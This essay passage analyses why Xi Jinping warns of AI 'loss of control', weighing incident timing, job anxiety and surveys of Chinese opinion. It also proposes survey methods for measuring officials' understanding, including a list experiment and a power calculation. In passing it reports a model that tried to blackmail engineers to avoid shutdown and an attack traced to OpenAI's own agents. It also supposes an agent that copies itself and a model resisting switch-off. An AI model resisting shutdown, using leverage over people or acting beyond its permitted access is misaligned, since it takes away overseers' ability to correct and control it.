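The AI incidents of 2026 happened too late to explain Xi's main warnings. He spoke of technology getting out of control in January, and the guidelines on AI agents came out in May. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, the day before the Shanghai speech, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July. Xi's drafters could have known of earlier laboratory experiments, such as one in which a model tried to blackmail engineers to avoid shutdown. The July attack may well have influenced what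 he told Trump in September and November, although he mostly repeated his earlier warnings.

Leaders might also be reacting to public anxiety. According to *Technological trade-offs*, a state think-tank found that the share of Chinese workers who worry that AI might take their jobs rose from 49 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025, and taxi drivers in Wuhan blame driverless cars for their troubles. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, says in the article that it is hard to know whether China's elites are worried about the technology itself or about this public anxiety. Fear of unemployment would explain why leaders talk about risk in general, but it does not explain well why they use the phrase "loss of control".

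Progress in AI best explains when Xi's warnings changed, and the Party's concern with control helps explain why he might find such warnings persuasive. Experts probably supplied some of the language he used. None of these explanations depends on his having studied chemical engineering.

### What nobody has measured

No published survey or interview study appears to measure how well Chinese officials understand frontier AI, so the closest evidence comes from surveys of other Chinese people. A survey of students at elite Chinese universities, published by the Jamestown Foundation, found less support for pausing AI development than two surveys elsewhere, one of which found 51 per cent of American adults in favour. The students also ranked misaligned AI last among the likely causes of human extinction. In a survey of Chinese people by Zeng Yi's Center for Long-Term AI, 27.4 per cent supported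 a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

In a good study, researchers would first ask officials how they think AI systems work. An official who believes that programmers write a chatbot's rules will expect them to be able to fix any fault. The researchers would then describe several incidents, such as a blackout, a forbidden political answer and an agent that copies itself, and ask which of them count as 失控. The most revealing questions would involve a sacrifice, such as whether the official would delay a leading company's new model by three months because the model had resisted being switched off in a test.

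Researchers could test the forum commenter's claim by randomly assigning officials to read either a technical or an emotional argument about loss of control, then asking how worried they are. If the commenter is right, the technical argument should worry officials more than the emotional one, and the difference should be larger among engineers than among other officials of the same rank in the same ministry.

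Many officials wouldn't answer honestly if their superiors might see the results. A list experiment is one way round this. Half the officials read four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half read the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should delay powerful AI models until people can reliably control them". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, then about 30 per cent of officials agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which ones.

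Suppose 50 per cent of engineers and 35 per cent of other officials understood the danger of losing control of AI. A survey would need about 170 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, even with direct questions. The Politburo began its current term with 24 members, so no survey could settle the matter for the top leaders. Party schools train enough mid-career officials, but researchers would need the Party's permission to survey them.
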